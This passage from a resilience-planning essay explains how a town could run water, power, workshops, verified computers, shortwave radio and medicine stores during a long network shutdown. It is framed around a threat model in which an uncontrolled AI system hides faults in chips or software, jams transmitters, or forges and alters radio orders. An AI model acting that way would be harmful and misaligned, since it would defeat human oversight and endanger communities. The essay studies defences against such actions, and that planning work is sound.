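| Hydro | 12 cubic metres a second falling 50 metres | As long as the river or reservoir lasts | Few, but often made for one site | None with a mechanical governor |
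| Solar | 30 megawatts of panels in a sunny place, plus batteries | Panels 25 years or more, batteries 10 to 15 | Inverters and batteries | None for a direct-current pump, essential for a town grid |
| Wood gas | 144 tonnes of dry wood a day | Years, if it stays dry | Filters, grates, engine parts | None |

A town with a river would do best to run its isolated grid mainly on hydroelectricity and keep diesel for starting up, dry spells and repairs. If diesel had to supply only a fifth of the electricity, the 90-day stock would last 450 days, and keeping the fuel fresh would be harder than making it last. A town without a river would probably start on diesel and use solar pumps to save fuel, but its electricity supply would still fall far short of normal consumption.

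### Large transformers

Power stations send electricity to cities through large transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it at the other end. The biggest weigh several hundred tonnes and have to travel on special road or rail vehicles. Manufacturers build most large transformers to order for a particular site, using copper windings and a grade of steel that few mills produce.

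In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put average delivery times in the United States at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. Those times apply when factories and shipping are working normally, and the wait would be much longer after an attack that destroyed dozens of transformers.

The United States has some shared spare transformers but no national stockpile. In 2015 Congress told the Department of Energy to plan a strategic transformer reserve, and in 2017 the department recommended relying on the industry's own programmes. In one of these, dating from 2006, utilities agree to sell spare transformers to a member that loses its own in a terrorist attack, once the president has declared an emergency. An attack by an AI system nobody controls may not qualify. In a 2012 trial, with open roads, fuel and cranes available,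 the Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three specially designed transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them working within a week.

A small island can avoid most of this problem. If the power station is near the town and supplies it at 10,000 or 20,000 volts, the island needs only transformers of a few tonnes each, which fit on an ordinary lorry. The town could keep several in a shed. Steelworks and chemical plants need far more power, so a country that wanted to restart them would still need the large transformers.

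Protecting a transformer costs much less than replacing it. Many large transformers already have a mechanical device, the Buchholz relay, which trips the breaker when an internal fault produces gas or a surge of oil. The relay works with a float and a flap, so no software change can stop it from detecting the fault. But a computer between the relay and the breaker could block the trip signal, so the signal should travel over a direct wire.

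## How would parts and machines be made?

The town can store spare transformers, but it cannot make them. A transformer needs copper wire, which is made by pulling copper through dies of a much harder material. Another machine cuts the dies, and its bearings come from a factory with its own steel, grinders and power supply. Any machine depends on hundreds of others in this way, so whoever plans a reserve has to decide what it will make and what it will store.

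### Closure

The fullest treatment of this problem comes from a 1980 NASA study, in which a team designed a 100-ton automated "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) explains closure by imagining that all the factory's machines are taken apart. The factory has closure if it can make every piece. If it can't, it cannot fully copy itself, and the missing pieces have to come from Earth.

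The factory has to be able to make each kind of part, and to make enough of them to keep up with demand. If a gear takes the town's only machinist two days and the town breaks five gears a week, the shop will fall behind. A shop can also lack the information it needs. If it downloads its cutting programs from a supplier, it depends on that supplier, however good its machines are.

Adding a machine to fill one gap can open others, because the new machine has parts of its own. Suppose each new kind of part requires, on average, a further a kinds of part in the machines that make it. A workshop that starts with 1,000 kinds ends up with

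1,000 / (1 − a).

If a is 0.5, the list has 2,000 kinds of part, and if a is 0.9, it has 10,000. If a is 1 or more, the list never ends. In practice, a probably falls as the workshop grows, because a new lathe uses mostly the same screws, shafts and motors as the old one.

A large enough economy can make all the parts and machines it needs to reproduce itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle repeat the observation that American factories, taken together, can clearly make more factories. The United States is less able to do this on its own today. According to *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a US government commission, China makes roughly half of the world's printed circuit boards, and losing that supply would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient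 set of machines was unknown, and nobody seems to have measured it since.

Ford's River Rouge complex, which the company began building outside Detroit in 1918, gives some idea of the scale. It covered 1,100 acres and turned iron ore, coal, limestone and timber into finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with making nearly all the parts. (They also count rubber from Ford's plantations in Brazil, but these produced very little.) But a plant that can make every part of a car still needs somebody to make its presses and lathes.

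### How many parts to store

Suppose a workshop needs 1,000 kinds of part to keep its own machines and the town's running, and can make 95% of them. If it uses two a year of each of the 50 kinds it cannot make, it must store 50 × 2 × 10 = 1,000 pieces to run for ten years without outside supply. If it could make 99%, only 10 kinds would be missing, and it would need to store 200 pieces.

A store with exactly 20 of each of 50 kinds of part would almost certainly run short of something. If breakages are random and average two a year for each kind, there is a 44% chance that the workshop will need more than 20 of any particular part in ten years. To have a 95% chance that none of the 50 runs out, it needs 35 of each, or 1,750 pieces.

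Choosing machines that share parts reduces the number of pieces needed. If 10 kinds of part did the work of those 50, and the total number of breakages stayed the same, about 1,270 pieces would give the same assurance. The town could achieve part of this reduction by buying the same model of pump for all its pumping stations.

The figure of 1,000 kinds is the right order of magnitude for a small factory. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study, estimates that the lunar seed factory would contain about a thousand kinds of part and a million pieces. The team never listed them, because it expected a full list to take tens of thousands of hours. It argued only that the factory could make the common classes of part, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, which makes closure plausible but doesn't prove it. The town has an easier job, because it can start from the parts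 lists in the manuals of machines it already owns.

### The last few per cent

Freitas and Gilbreath cite estimates that factories in space could make 90% to 96% of what they needed. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts", because the system needs them in small amounts and cannot make them itself. Freitas and Gilbreath give microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples.

Ball bearings are hard to make because they have to be so accurate. A good machinist on a manual lathe can get a shaft right to about a hundredth of a millimetre, but the balls in an ordinary ball bearing are round to within a thousandth or better. They are also made of very clean chromium steel, which comes from specialised mills. The town's shop can instead cast a plain bearing, a bronze sleeve in which the shaft turns on a film of oil. Most machinery ran on plain bearings before 1900, but they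 waste more power than ball bearings and need regular oiling.

Seals and cutting tools have similar substitutes. A modern water pump often seals the shaft with two hard rings polished almost perfectly flat. The older method is to pack greased rope around the shaft and let some water drip out. Good cutting tools stay hard when hot because they contain metals such as tungsten, molybdenum or cobalt. A smith can make tools from plain carbon steel, but they soften at a couple of hundred degrees, so the machinist has to cut at about half the speed.

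Rare materials cause the same difficulty earlier in the supply chain. The NASA team calculated that a lunar factory could get more than 90% of the material it needed by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Supplying all 84 chemical elements in a list based on American industry would take nearly 3,000 kilograms, because some are very scarce. A factory designed around 18 elements would need only 45 kilograms. The Moon is a poor place to mine, so these numbers don't apply on Earth, but a town would also benefit from using machines made of iron, copper and tin wherever those metals are adequate.

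*Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) starts from a list of materials available on the Moon and designs the machine to suit them. For a reserve, the same approach would mean commissioning a pump that a small foundry could copy, even if it were heavier and less efficient than any on the market.

### A core workshop

A plausible core for the town would have manually controlled machine tools, a foundry, welding equipment, a few basic chemicals, measuring standards and drawings on paper.

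| Part of the core | What it can produce | What it cannot produce | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual lathes and milling machines | Shafts, screws, gears, pump impellers, most parts of another lathe | Ball bearings, very hard or very accurate surfaces | Cutting tools, oil, belts |
| Foundry | Pump bodies, pulleys, bronze bearings, rough shapes for the lathe to finish | Wire, sheet, tube, springs | Charcoal or coke, sand, crucibles |
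| Welding and forging | Frames, tanks, hand tools, repairs to cracked steel | Precise parts, reliable joints in many special alloys | Electrodes or gas |
| Basic chemicals | Lime, lye, soap, bleach | Synthetic rubber, most plastics, modern lubricants | Salt, limestone, wood, electricity |
| Measuring standards | Parts that fit machines from other workshops | New standards of length or weight as good as the old | Almost nothing |
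| Paper drawings | Repeat copies of a known part | The skill to make it | Almost nothing |

Metal would be plentiful at first. A town of twenty thousand people in a rich country may have ten thousand cars, each containing nearly a tonne of steel. Shaping the steel would be harder. The foundry could melt scrap iron, aluminium and bronze, but rolling steel into thin sheet or drawing it into wire takes large machines that few towns have. A reserve should therefore store bar, sheet, tube and wire as well as finished parts.

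Casting and machining work best together. According to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, plaster moulds can produce small aluminium parts accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre. That is accurate enough for a bracket or a pump cover. A bearing surface has to be about ten times more accurate, so the machinist finishes it on the lathe and leaves the rest of the part as cast.

A workshop can make some of its own machine tools. Around 1980 the American metalworker David Gingery began publishing a series of books that starts with building a charcoal foundry in a bucket. The reader casts the parts of a small lathe in scrap aluminium, uses the half-finished lathe to help finish it, and goes on to build other machine tools. Gingery still bought the electric motor, steel bar and bolts.

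Machining parts manually takes many more people than using computer-controlled machines. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a computer-controlled system at the Ingersoll-Rand company in which six machine tools made about 500 different parts with a crew of four per shift. They report that the same output would have taken about 30 manual machines and 30 operators. The town might sensibly use computer-controlled machines behind an air gap until their electronics fail, and keep manual machines for use after that.

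Measuring standards matter because a pump shaft made on the town's lathe has to fit a bearing put in storage years earlier. A workshop can make a flat surface without having one to copy. The machinist rubs three iron plates together in pairs with marking dye and scrapes down the high spots. Two plates can fit each other while one is slightly hollow and the other slightly domed, but three plates can all fit one another only if they are flat. Scraping can't establish the length of a millimetre, so the town also needs a set of gauge blocks, which are hard blocks of known thickness. A 100-millimetre steel block grows by about 0.006 millimetres when it warms by five degrees, so the machinist should let the block and the workpiece reach the same temperature before comparing them.

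An isolated plant could make some of the chemicals it would otherwise need delivered. The town's waterworks uses 6 kilograms of chlorine a day. Staff could replace this with bleach made by passing a current through salt water, which would take about 20 kilograms of salt and 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. A year's supply would take about 7 tonnes of salt, which keeps indefinitely in a dry shed. The best electrodes have a rare-metal coating that the town could not make, so it would have to store a few spares. Carbon electrodes also work but wear out faster.

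### The Global Village Construction Set

Open Source Ecology, a network of engineers and farmers based in Missouri, has spent years trying to design something like this core. Its Global Village Construction Set is a planned collection of 50 machines, including a tractor, a lathe, a sawmill and an induction furnace, with free instructions for building them. In July 2011, the founder, Marcin Jakubowski, said in P2P Foundation's *Open Source Ecology* that he planned to finish all 50 by the end of 2012, which he thought might cost as much as $4 million. He suggested that a village of about 200 people could then make all its technology from local resources.

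The project has fallen far short of this. Open Source Ecology's *OSE Current Status* counts 18 prototypes by April 2018, including houses and a greenhouse, which were not among the 50 machines. The completion date has moved to the end of 2028, according to the group's *GVCS State of Completion*, which lists finished building guides for a tractor, a brick press, a soil pulveriser, a hydraulic power unit and a 3D printer. The group's *Blog Posts 2025* (2025) estimated that finishing the set would take another $50 million over four years.

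Enthusiasts in several countries built more than 110 of the machines it did finish within a few years of the project's launch in 2008, according to an article by the journalist Tiffany Ng that the trade association FPSA (2025) republished. One Texan with little engineering background downloaded the plans for the brick press, built one and started a business selling bricks. Ng puts the cost of building the tractor at $12,000, compared with about $120,000 for an average commercial one. These builds are decent evidence that amateurs can make working machines from good drawings. But the drawings are online, so a town that wanted them for a reserve would have to print them first.

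Jakubowski's work is much weaker evidence of closure, because he builds with reclaimed materials and off-the-shelf parts. The tractor therefore depends on factories that make engines, hoses, valves and bearings. The machines that would reduce this dependence are the least developed. In Open Source Ecology's *GVCS Tools Status*, a table that the group calls outdated as of 2014, the rows for the wire mill, press forge, electric motor and hydraulic motor are empty. Jakubowski's main project is now houses. He also excludes advanced semiconductors from his stated aim, grouping them with coffee and bananas as exotic imports.

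### Why a chip plant makes a poor reserve

Chip production belongs outside the core workshop too. Isaacs (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the semiconductor industry, said that making a packaged chip takes 1,000 to 1,500 steps and that a product might cross international borders about 70 times before reaching its buyer. A leading-edge plant costs well over $10 billion and can use 100 megawatts, twenty times the minimum supply for a town of 100,000. It also needs a steady flow of extremely pure gases and chemicals, and specialists from the companies that built its tools, so its owner could not leave it idle for ten years and expect it to start.

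A small chip plant would not be much easier to supply than a large one, because it would need most of the same tools and chemicals to make far fewer chips. Freitas and Merkle quote the remark that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips, which makes chips a leading example of "vitamin parts", the parts a plant has to bring in from outside. But a reserve could store chips in very little space. Many of the simple controller chips in pumps and machine tools weigh less than a gram, and a thousand of them fit in a shoebox.

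Older chips are far easier to make. Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, with details around a hundredth of a millimetre wide. By 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, had made working chips in his parents' garage with 100 transistors and details about as wide as the 4004's. He used second-hand equipment and bought the silicon wafers.

The step from 100 transistors to 2,300 is harder than it sounds. If each transistor has a 99.9% chance of working, a chip with 100 of them works about 90% of the time:

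0.999^100 ≈ 0.90.

With 2,300 transistors, the chance that they all work is only 10%. A modern processor has billions, so its maker has to get almost every one right. A university laboratory or a small specialist plant could probably make amplifiers, simple logic and perhaps a 1970s processor, which would be enough to control a pump. It could not make the chips in a laptop or a mobile phone. Without purified silicon from outside, it could not make anything for long.

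A small workshop can etch or mill simple circuit boards from stored copper-clad sheet, so China's share of production is less of a concern for these. The finest boards, with many layers, need a factory.

### Computers from before a chosen date

A town that wants computers should therefore store them. To guard against faults that an AI system might have hidden in them, it can store machines and software made before a chosen date. A computer built in 2019 and never updated cannot contain a fault that an AI system designed in 2026.

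The choice of date depends on a judgement about when AI systems first became able to hide something harmful in a chip design or a program. An earlier date is safer in this respect, but it means older machines and scarcer spare parts. It also doesn't protect against sabotage by people, such as Stuxnet, which came well before modern AI. Old software has known weaknesses that its makers have since fixed. These matter much less on a computer that never connects to anything, though staff could still bring in an attack on a memory stick. Typing in data from paper is slow, but much safer than using a memory stick.

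Storage has to begin before anyone has a reason to cheat. Someone who buys a computer labelled 2019 in 2030 has to trust the seller, whereas a town that has kept one sealed in its own store only has to trust the storekeeper. Several institutions could keep copies of software in different places and later compare them byte for byte. They could also print a short digital fingerprint of each program in a newspaper. The fingerprint is easier to check than a whole copy, but it relies on cryptography, while a direct comparison does not.

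### Checking that software matches its source code

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then turns it into machine code, which the computer runs and which is very hard to read. An inspector who finds nothing wrong in the source code still doesn't know what is in the machine code.

A reproducible build closes part of this gap. Two groups that do not trust each other separately compile the same source code with the same version of the compiler, then compare the resulting machine code. If every bit matches the stored copy, nobody has altered that copy since it was compiled. This works only if the developers have removed accidental differences between builds, such as the time of the build. Volunteers at Debian, a widely used free operating system, have done this for most of its thousands of programs.

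Both groups would miss a fault in the compiler itself. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a secret entrance to the login program. It also recognises its own source code and builds the same behaviour into every new version of itself. Neither program's source code shows any sign of this, and recompiling them with that compiler does not remove it.

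The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the suspect compiler is A, and the inspectors have its source code and an unrelated compiler, T. They use T to compile A's source code. The result, A1, has different machine code from A, because T translates differently, but it should behave as the source code describes. They then use A1 to compile the same source code, which gives A2. If A matches its source code and builds are reproducible, A2 is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's trick, the two differ, unless T has the same trick. T can be slow and primitive, so a compiler from the 1990s might be a good choice.

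Another approach is to build software up from a program small enough for a person to check by hand. In 2023 developers of GNU Guix, a system for building free software, showed that they could build their compilers from a 357-byte program through a chain of increasingly capable tools. But the chain still runs on an existing computer and operating system, so the inspectors have to trust those or repeat the work on several different machines.

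None of these methods finds an unnoticed fault in the source code itself, so somebody still has to read the code. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read a 5,000-line pump program in 25 hours. The core of the Linux operating system has about 40 million lines and would take more than a century of full-time work. A reserve should therefore run its pumps and generators on short programs without a general operating system, and keep the laptops for drawings and records.

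The chip is the last thing to check, and old designs are also easier to check. In 2010 a group of enthusiasts published a working simulation of the 6502, a 1975 processor with about 3,500 transistors, which they had reconstructed from microscope photographs. A town could send a few chips from each batch to a laboratory to be examined the same way, which destroys them, and store the rest. This wouldn't work for a modern processor, because its parts are too small for an ordinary microscope and far too numerous to trace by eye.

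## How would people communicate and verify messages?

The computers in the town's store can hold drawings and control a pump, but they can't help staff find out what is happening elsewhere in the country. Suppose, on the fortieth day of a national network shutdown, a radio operator brings the manager of the waterworks an order to plug the network cable back in because the danger is over. The night shifts at the pumping stations can end if the government sent the order, but an AI system could have sent it, and plugging in the cable would then let that system into the pumps.

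The town therefore needs a way to send messages without the internet and a way to check that they came from a person with authority. Engineers solved the first problem about a century ago. People have mostly checked who sent a message by recognising the sender's voice or writing style, and AI systems can now imitate both.

### Wires within the town

The town can use cyclists, handheld radios or wire to send messages a few kilometres. A pair of old field telephones needs only batteries and two copper wires, and works over ten kilometres or more without software. The digital-rights group EFF recommends small radios, costing about $20, that pass text messages directly between people in a neighbourhood or city. These radios run software and usually work through a phone, so the town would have to store the radios and phones in advance.

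Ordinary copper landlines depend on a telephone exchange, which has been a computer for decades. This makes them less useful than they seem, even though batteries at the exchange keep them working when a house loses electricity. The wires themselves are still valuable, because a few pairs running directly between the waterworks, the power station, the clinic and the town hall would bypass the exchange.

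Companies are now abandoning those wires. Britain's analogue telephone network closes on 31 January 2027, and about a million copper lines are still in use (Telecompaper, *Openreach warns one million copper lines still need to migrate to fibre*). In April 2026, the network company Openreach began telling providers about a pilot of emergency lines (Mark Jackson, *Openreach Pilot Emergency UK Phone Lines for 2027 Analogue Switch-Off*, 2026). The European Union is pushing to retire copper networks by 2035 (Euronews, *One million UK customers at risk as end of analogue phone line looms*, 2026).

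In March 2026 the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, gave companies blanket permission to limit copper voice services to existing customers. AT&T plans to retire most of its copper outside California by the end of 2029, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Approved to Discontinue Service at More Than 30% of Copper Footprint*. The company estimates that maintaining its roughly 4,600 copper exchanges costs $6 billion a year, or about $1.3 million each. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, says copper is also ageing and increasingly vulnerable to theft and natural disaster. Preserving the whole public network, as some security specialists wanted in 2017, would be poor value for a reserve. Buying a few direct copper pairs before AT&T removes them would cost far less, though somebody would have to repair them.

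### How shortwave crosses a continent

The town would need shortwave radio (3 to 30 megahertz) to reach the capital or another country. Shortwave signals travel up to the ionosphere, a region that starts about 50 kilometres up and extends beyond 500, where electrons freed from atoms by the Sun's radiation bend them back towards the ground. Space Weather Services' *Introduction to HF radio propagation* (2016) gives a maximum of about 4,000 kilometres for one hop. The signal can then reflect off the ground for another hop, so it can travel the 6,295 kilometres from Sydney to Singapore in as few as two. Because it needs no cable, satellite or relay station on the way, an AI system would have nothing to take over between the two radios.

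However, the operator has to choose the right frequency for the time of day. In daylight, the lowest part of the ionosphere absorbs the lower frequencies. After sunset that part fades, but the upper part also thins, and the higher frequencies escape into space. The best choice also changes with the season and the solar cycle. For Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, volunteers planned to run their radio network on two bands at once because one had been working badly, according to ARRL's *Radio Amateurs Prepare for Hurricane Isaias* (2026).

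The town's radio signal may be clear at a station 1,000 kilometres away but not reach the next valley. The part of the signal that travels along the ground fades within about 100 kilometres over land, and the reflected part may come down much farther away. Urgent Communications' *HF makes a comeback* describes the usual remedy, which is to use a lower frequency and an antenna that sends the signal almost straight up, so that it comes down all around the town.

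Shortwave radio is slow. RTX's *High-performance modem, with a variety of waveforms to meet your needs*, a manufacturer's page, gives a top speed of 9,600 bits per second for reflected signals in an ordinary channel, and the slowest setting it lists is 75. A 500-page manual has about 1.5 million characters, or 12 million bits, so sending it would take 21 minutes at the top speed and 44 hours at the slowest, assuming no errors. Military radios that use much wider channels can reach 240,000 bits per second, according to AFCEA, but a town is unlikely to own one. A town should use shortwave for orders, news and short questions, and store its manuals locally.

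Amateur radios don't need much power. Firearms News gives about 25 amps at 13.8 volts for typical sets, which is 345 watts, and a car can supply that. A 100-watt solar panel in a sunny place would power a little over an hour of transmission a day. The antenna for the 7-megahertz band can be 20 metres of wire between two trees.

### A network for a world without industry

Denkenberger and colleagues proposed a shortwave network of ten large stations and 4,000 receivers, which at first would work in one direction only. The stations would quickly broadcast that there was a plan and no need to panic, and then explain how to get water, food and shelter. Planners would need replies over the following months, because events never go entirely to plan. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest finding undamaged radios and generators so that many cities could answer.

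There may be plenty of radios to find. Based on an estimate published in 2004, there are three million amateur operators worldwide, perhaps half of them licensed for shortwave. The proposed budget does not depend on any of these people. The equipment is expected to last for decades, but nobody knows how many shortwave sets are in storage, unplugged, with their own power supply.

The proposal's weak point is probably staffing. Even if the ten large stations cost nothing, $5 million spread over 4,000 receivers is $1,250 each. That might buy a receiver, a battery and a solar panel, and the town could supply a printer and a laptop from its store of old computers. But it leaves very little to pay someone to test the equipment every month for twenty years.

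### The operators who exist today

The US government already coordinates something similar for officials. CISA's *SHARES FAQs* describes a voluntary network of shortwave stations, belonging to government agencies, infrastructure companies and disaster organisations, that pass emergency messages when normal systems fail. Ordinary broadcasters could help too. *Connectivity of a Broadcast Station Network*, a RAND study (Lindholm, 1962), modelled a backup command network made of existing low-power radio stations and concluded that it was already technically possible. Shortwave can also reach the public when other media are blacked out. In 2026 the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) began broadcasting news to Iran for two hours a day, according to its *Media blackout in Iran*.

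Amateur radio operators have the most recent practice at communicating when networks fail. When an earthquake struck Colombia on 10 August 2026, one group happened to be working at its relay station. Mobile networks failed immediately, and so did the relays, because the switch to the backup generator did not work. According to ARRL's *Colombian Amateurs Help in Earthquake Response; Clear Frequencies Requested* (2026), the group restored its own relays and those of other services on the site within 15 minutes. If nobody had been there, the backup power would have been useless until someone climbed up to the site.

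Some amateur radio operations depend on the internet. During Hurricane Isaias, the amateur radio station at the US National Hurricane Center also took reports by email and over internet voice links. An exercise for a network shutdown would have to forbid both.

People also stop using radio when something easier comes along. Denkenberger and colleagues note that ships use shortwave less now that satellite phones are cheap. Amateurs keep using radio because they enjoy it, but a town can't assume enough of them will live nearby. The town could give its radio operators a regular job, such as exchanging weekly figures for diesel and chlorine stocks with neighbouring towns.

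### Known faces and code words

On 28 February 2026, about twelve hours after the war with Iran began, radio enthusiasts picked up a new shortwave station on which a man read out numbers in Persian. *V32*, an account by the listeners' group Priyom, reports that the voice changed after two days. The group's experienced listeners could not tell whether the new voice was another person or an AI speech program, so a tired operator at a waterworks could not be expected to tell from the sound either.

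Recognising the person who delivers a message is still good evidence that it is genuine. If the deputy mayor, whom the manager has known for fifteen years, walks in with a signed order, the manager can rule out an AI imitation. A cyclist can bring a message from a town 40 kilometres away in about three hours. An order from a distant capital needs a chain of couriers, each known to the next. If each of six couriers has a 99% chance of passing the order on faithfully, the whole chain has about a 94% chance, so an important order should travel by two routes. Before an emergency, couriers can also deliver secrets that people can later use to check radio messages.

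The simplest such secret is a code word. The government gives the waterworks manager a sealed envelope containing the word "juniper", and a genuine order to reconnect will include it. The word works only once, because anyone listening can repeat it afterwards. The American network's flag word, "SHARES", marks a message as urgent but doesn't identify the sender, because the word is public. According to CISA's *Accessing SHARES*, an operator needs only that word to get a message through.

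A secret word alone can't verify an order, because an attacker who intercepts the word can attach it to a different order. Suppose the government transmits "Stay disconnected, juniper". An AI system with a transmitter could jam the message at the waterworks, pick up the word elsewhere, and send the waterworks "Reconnect, juniper". To prevent this, the check has to depend on the content of the order.

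### An authentication table

An authentication table solves this by giving each order a different random number each day. The government and the waterworks hold the only two copies, on paper.

| Order | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay disconnected | 418 | 052 | 937 |
| Reconnect the waterworks | 760 | 391 | 204 |
| Send diesel to the clinic | 125 | 883 | 649 |

On Tuesday the government transmits "Stay disconnected, 052". An AI system that hears this can repeat it, which does no harm. To forge an order to reconnect, it needs the code 391, which nobody has transmitted. A recording of a Tuesday order won't work on Wednesday, because the codes change each day.

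A single guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but one guess a day for a year has a 31% chance:

1 − 0.999^365 ≈ 0.31.

With six-digit numbers, the chance over a year falls to about 1 in 2,700. The staff should also treat a wrong number as a warning and send a courier to ask about it.

A long list of orders would need a very large table. Instead, the two sides can share a pair of random numbers, a and b, for each message, both between 0 and 996. If m is the number of the order, the check number is the remainder when

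a × m + b

is divided by 997. With a = 358, b = 721 and order 12, the sum is 5,017 and the remainder is 32. For order 13 the answer would be 390. A listener who knows only that order 12 goes with 32 can't work this out, because every possible value of a fits what they heard and each gives a different answer for order 13. Each pair works for one message only, since check numbers for two different orders would reveal both a and b.

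A correct number shows that the sender has the table, not that the sender is human or has authority. If an official photographs the table with a phone, an AI system may get a copy. The waterworks could require numbers from two officials with separate tables for the order to reconnect. This protects against the theft of one table, but not against someone who persuades both officials to send the order.

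### Keeping a message secret

Many messages need no secrecy. Everyone should hear a warning to boil water, for example, and many countries forbid radio amateurs to send coded messages. If the town wants to keep the location of its diesel secret, it can encrypt messages about it with a one-time pad, a list of random numbers that the sender and receiver both have.

The operator numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. To send the word PUMP, the operator adds the next four numbers on the pad to the letters' numbers, in order, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25.

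| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | P = 15 | U = 20 | M = 12 | P = 15 |
| Pad | 7 | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 22 | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Transmitted | W | N | P | L |

The receiver subtracts the same numbers and gets PUMP. A listener learns only the message's length from WNPL. If the pad numbers had been 4, 20, 1 and 22, the same letters would have meant STOP, and every other four-letter word has its own set of pad numbers that would produce it. More computing power doesn't help the listener, because nothing shows which set was used. The method also doesn't rely on the kind of mathematics in which AI companies found weaknesses in December 2026.

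This holds only if the pad is truly random, is at least as long as the message, reaches both sides secretly in advance, and is never used twice. If an operator uses the same numbers for two messages, a listener can subtract one transmission from the other, which cancels out the pad and leaves the difference between two ordinary texts. A codebreaker can often work out both texts from that difference. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had issued duplicate pad pages.

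The town can make a pad by repeatedly drawing one of 26 numbered tiles from a bag, writing its number on carbon paper and putting it back. At five seconds a draw, a year's supply for one 100-letter message a day would take about 51 hours. A computer would be faster, but the town would have to trust it.

Spies have long used one-time pads with stations that read out numbers. Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website on the history of codes, reports that several espionage cases have confirmed the practice. The later messages from one such station, which broadcast in Persian, each had 181 groups of five digits after a short header and lasted 20 minutes. At two digits per letter, that is about 450 letters, or some 80 words. Akin Fernandez, an authority on such stations, calls the code "absolutely unbreakable" in RFE/RL's *Random Numbers, Persian Code*.

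A message encrypted with a one-time pad can't be read without the pad, but it is very easy to alter. Suppose an AI system guesses that WNPL means PUMP. Changing PUMP to STOP means shifting its letters by +3, −1, +2 and 0 places in the alphabet. Without knowing the pad, the system applies the same shifts to WNPL and transmits ZMRL. The receiver subtracts the pad numbers, 7, 19, 3 and 22, reads STOP and sees nothing wrong. A secret order therefore still needs a number from the authentication table.

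### Jamming and silence

Shortwave broadcasts can be traced to the sender's location. Listeners traced the Persian station to an American military base near Stuttgart, and suspect that US intelligence runs it. People who only receive stay hidden. RTE Brainstorm's *How the Iran war has seen the return of Cold War spycraft* (2026) compares them to ships watching a lighthouse from a dark sea. A town that only listens can't test the sender by asking a question, but it doesn't need to if it has a table that lists a number for each order.

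An opponent can also jam the signal. On 4 March a jammer that Priyom identifies as Iranian began transmitting noise on the Persian station's frequency. The station changed frequency, and the jammer took ten days to follow it. When the station moved back, the jammer followed during the same broadcast. In peacetime, emergency networks rely largely on other operators voluntarily keeping frequencies clear. In November 2026 a coordinator asked amateurs to keep two frequencies clear during floods in Honduras, according to ARRL's *Radio Club of Honduras Requests Protection for Emergency Frequencies* (2026). An AI system that controlled transmitters could ignore such a request. It would need powerful transmitters, which people could locate, though that might take days.

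The town should therefore decide beforehand what its staff will do if they hear nothing. The safest rule is probably to stay disconnected until a valid order arrives. Under that rule, jamming could keep the waterworks isolated longer than necessary, until a courier got through.

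## Which medicines could be stored or made?

If jamming kept the town disconnected for an extra month, the waterworks could keep running, but the clinic would use up another month's medicine. How soon patients came to harm would depend on their treatment. Antibiotic tablets keep for years in a dry cupboard, while insulin and most vaccines need a refrigerator. People with kidney failure usually need a machine to clean their blood (dialysis) three times a week, and many die within a week or two without it. A software fault can stop ventilators and drug pumps even if the drugs are still good.

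Staff can do some of this equipment's work by hand. A nurse can hang a bag of fluid above the bed and set the flow by counting drops, or squeeze a rubber bag to breathe for a patient. Someone has to keep squeezing the rubber bag for as long as the patient needs it, so the clinic could manage this during an operation but not for ten people with pneumonia.

### How long drugs keep

Manufacturers usually give a drug a shelf life of one to five years, based on how long they have tested it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tests older drugs for the military in its Shelf Life Extension Program. The military stores the drugs in their original sealed containers under controlled conditions. When a lot (one production batch) nears its expiry date, FDA laboratories check samples for strength, impurities and appearance. If the results suggest the lot will pass every test for at least another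 year, it gets a new expiry date, and the laboratories retest it later.

*Stability Profiles of Drug Products Extended beyond Labeled Expiration Dates* (Lyon, Taylor and colleagues, 2006) reports results for 3,005 lots of 122 products. The FDA extended the expiration dates of 88% of the lots, by an average of 66 months. Three nerve-agent treatments account for 42% of the lots, and the FDA extended 92% of the rest. The 66-month average probably understates how long the drugs last, because the military stopped testing nearly half of the extended lots before they failed.

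| Product | Lots tested | Lots extended | Average extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin tablets (antibiotic) | 242 | 242 | 55 months |
| Doxycycline capsules (antibiotic) | 13 | 13 | 50 months |
| Morphine in syringes | 13 | 13 | 89 months |
| Atropine autoinjectors (nerve agents) | 687 | 495 | 57 months |
| Adrenaline cartridges | 33 | 17 | 22 months |
| Mefloquine tablets (malaria) | 21 | 7 | 36 months |
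| Albuterol for inhaling (asthma) | 2 | 0 | None |

How long a drug keeps can vary greatly from lot to lot. Five of seven lots of one injectable penicillin failed at the first test, while the other two lasted more than five extra years. Somebody therefore has to test each lot, and *Threats posed by stockpiles of expired pharmaceuticals in low- and middle-income countries* points out that this is feasible only where laboratories can do it. The town could send samples away in normal times, but after a shutdown its pharmacist would have to guess which lots were still good.

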